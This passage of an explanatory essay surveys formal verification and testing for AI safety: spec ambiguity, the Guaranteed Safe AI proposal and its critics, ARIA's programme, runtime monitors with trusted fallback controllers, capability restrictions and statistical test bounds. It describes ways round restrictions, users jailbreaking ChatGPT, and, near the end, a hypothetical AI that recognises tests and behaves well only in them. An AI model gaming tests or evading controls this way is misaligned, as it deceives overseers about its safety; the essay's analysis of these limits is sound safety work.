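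Another problem is that English sentences with "all" can be ambiguous, as Daniel Berry and Erik Kamsties warned in *The Syntactically Dangerous All and Plural in Specifications* (2005). For example, "All robots report to a supervisor" could mean that they share one supervisor or that each has its own. If a warehouse has two supervisors, each in charge of half the robots, the sentence is false on the first reading and true on the second. Anyone who translates it into logic has to choose a reading, and a machine will then check that reading even if the writer meant the other.

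Robot experiments offer some recent evidence of mismatches between English instructions and formal conditions. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that write programs for robots and other machines, cites an analysis of failed attempts at robot tasks. In about a quarter of them, the formal test of success included a condition that was missing from the instruction or contradicted it. Because the analysis covered only failures, it couldn't show how often a faulty condition let bad work pass, which is the more important error for safety.

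An AI translator can write several candidate formulas for people to compare, as with PICK, but comparing them won't reveal a mistake that they all share.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to use these methods to build safety guarantees for powerful AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes three components. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI or its output meets the specification according to the world model. Only plans with such a proof would go ahead, so nobody would need to understand how the AI came up with them. The proof could show that a harm never happens, or only that its probability stays below some limit.

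The paper ranks safety specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, where the specification covers everything people might want in every context. Asking a pool of human judges for their intuitions is level 1.

The software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal replaces one problem with another, because someone now has to show that the world model matches the world. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* makes a similar point about the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but the guarantee did not cover the physical landing, or even a short circuit in the computer.

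A later essay, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, accepts that the guarantees are only about a model. It argues that the model doesn't have to be exact as long as it allows for everything that could happen. For instance, a model of a warehouse needn't predict where people will walk if it includes everywhere they could reach by running. The proof then covers all their possible movements, but the robot has to stop whenever somebody might get in its way. If a worker rides a scooter, though, they can reach places the model doesn't include, and the proof no longer applies.

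Small doubts about the model also add up. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that it proves safe will stay safe for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With one step per second and an ε of one in 10,000, this guarantee falls to about 70% after an hour and to almost nothing after a day. The plan may still be safe, since an error in the model needn't cause an accident, but the proof is no longer much evidence that it is. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving a system for a limited period and shutting it down at the end unless a new proof is ready.

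The proposal's defenders and critics agree on some of its limits. The essay says that the approach suits electricity grids and supply chains, which engineers understand well, but not chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safe conversation. Dickson doesn't expect proofs about chatbots either. The two sides disagree more about biology. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving DNA safe for humans would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The essay proposes the easier target of proving that none of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. This requirement would also rule out some useful gene therapies, and the essay concedes that its wider plan for biological defence is too hard for now.

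The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded a programme based on these ideas since 2024, but the programme's priorities have changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so the programme no longer needed to develop specialised ones. It moved £18 million from that work to tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs. In *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 plan for the rest of the programme, Ammann makes cybersecurity the first priority and says that timely international agreement to require such proofs has become less likely.

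Software is a sensible place to start because more of what matters is inside the computer. Ammann points to seL4, the core of an operating system. Programmers proved it correct, and it held up when experts attacked systems that used it, including a manned helicopter. She expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit carefully. The programme, due to end in 2027, is also funding research on how to help people with these audits.

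### Stopping a plan in time

Even if nobody can prove that a plan is safe, a runtime monitor can check the one case that is actually happening and intervene when something goes wrong. But a monitor that waits until the system breaks a rule may be too late. Suppose the robot travels at 2 metres per second and, when braking, slows by 1 metre per second every second. It needs 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 metres to stop. If the monitor checks its position twice a second, the robot can travel another metre before the brakes come on. To keep the robot out of the bay, the monitor's braking threshold has to be at least 3 metres from the bay.

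The monitor therefore has to check whether the robot can still be kept safe, as well as whether it is safe now. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design with two controllers. The advanced controller, such as an AI, runs the system as long as a simpler, trusted controller could still bring it back to safety. If the next few steps would make that impossible, the trusted controller takes over. Engineers don't have to prove that the AI is always safe, only that the switch always happens in time and that the trusted controller can bring the system back to safety.

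The monitor has to detect irreversible harms before they happen, because no backup controller can retrieve patient records once an agent has sent them to an outside server. If it checks each action separately, it can miss dangers that come from an earlier step, as in the report.csv case. A safe fallback doesn't always exist either. For example, a robot that brakes suddenly may stop in front of a forklift.

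### Taking options away

Restricting what a system can do leaves fewer cases to check. If the warehouse robot can no longer turn left, a ten-move plan has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible routes instead of 59,049. At ten seconds each, a person could check them in under three hours instead of 164. Some of the remaining routes could still be unsafe, so it is better to remove the dangerous action itself. An engineer could lock the gate to the bay, or give the hospital's agent no tool for sending data. The safety claim would then depend mainly on a few facts about locks or tools, as in Alice's argument about the locked gate.

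Those facts can be harder to establish than they look. An agent that can only save files could still leak records if it saves them in a folder that a maintenance routine copies to an outside server. An agent with command-line access can probably do most of what its missing tools would have allowed. Restrictions also make a system less useful, which gives people a reason to get around them. Hatfield-Dodds argues that even an AI that only gives advice is easy to turn into an agent, because someone can repeatedly ask it for the best next action as a robot command and carry out each one.

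### What three million clean runs show

Testing can't show that a system never fails, but it can show that failures are probably rare. If the system fails in a share p of cases, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After n trials without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. A system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all n trials.

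If a system completes 100 runs without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand takes 3,000 runs, and below one in a million takes about three million. One robot making 100 runs a day would need 82 years to complete three million, although a fleet or a good simulator could do it much sooner. Dalrymple and colleagues say that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a safety driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That is only weak evidence, because a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of the same record. For 95% confidence, the car would have to cover three million miles. Even then, a fleet that drove a million miles a day could have about one failure a day.

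The formula also requires the trials to be independent. If a simulator runs the robot three million times on only 100 floor plans, and the floor plan largely decides whether the robot fails, the test provides little more evidence than 100 independent trials. The limit is then closer to 3% than to one in a million.

The trials must also represent real use, which is hard to ensure when people adapt to the system. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, so a record from the early years would no longer apply. Some people also look for failures on purpose. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. A request that makes a model misbehave may be one in a million among ordinary requests, but it is no longer rare once someone finds it and posts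 it online.

An AI system can also adapt to the tests. Suppose it fails in 1% of real cases but can recognise a test and never fails in one. It will pass all three million trials, and the formula will put its failure rate below one in a million, when the true rate is 10,000 times higher. Even a system that behaves the same way in tests as in real use will change after the trials if it keeps learning, so the results will apply to an earlier version.
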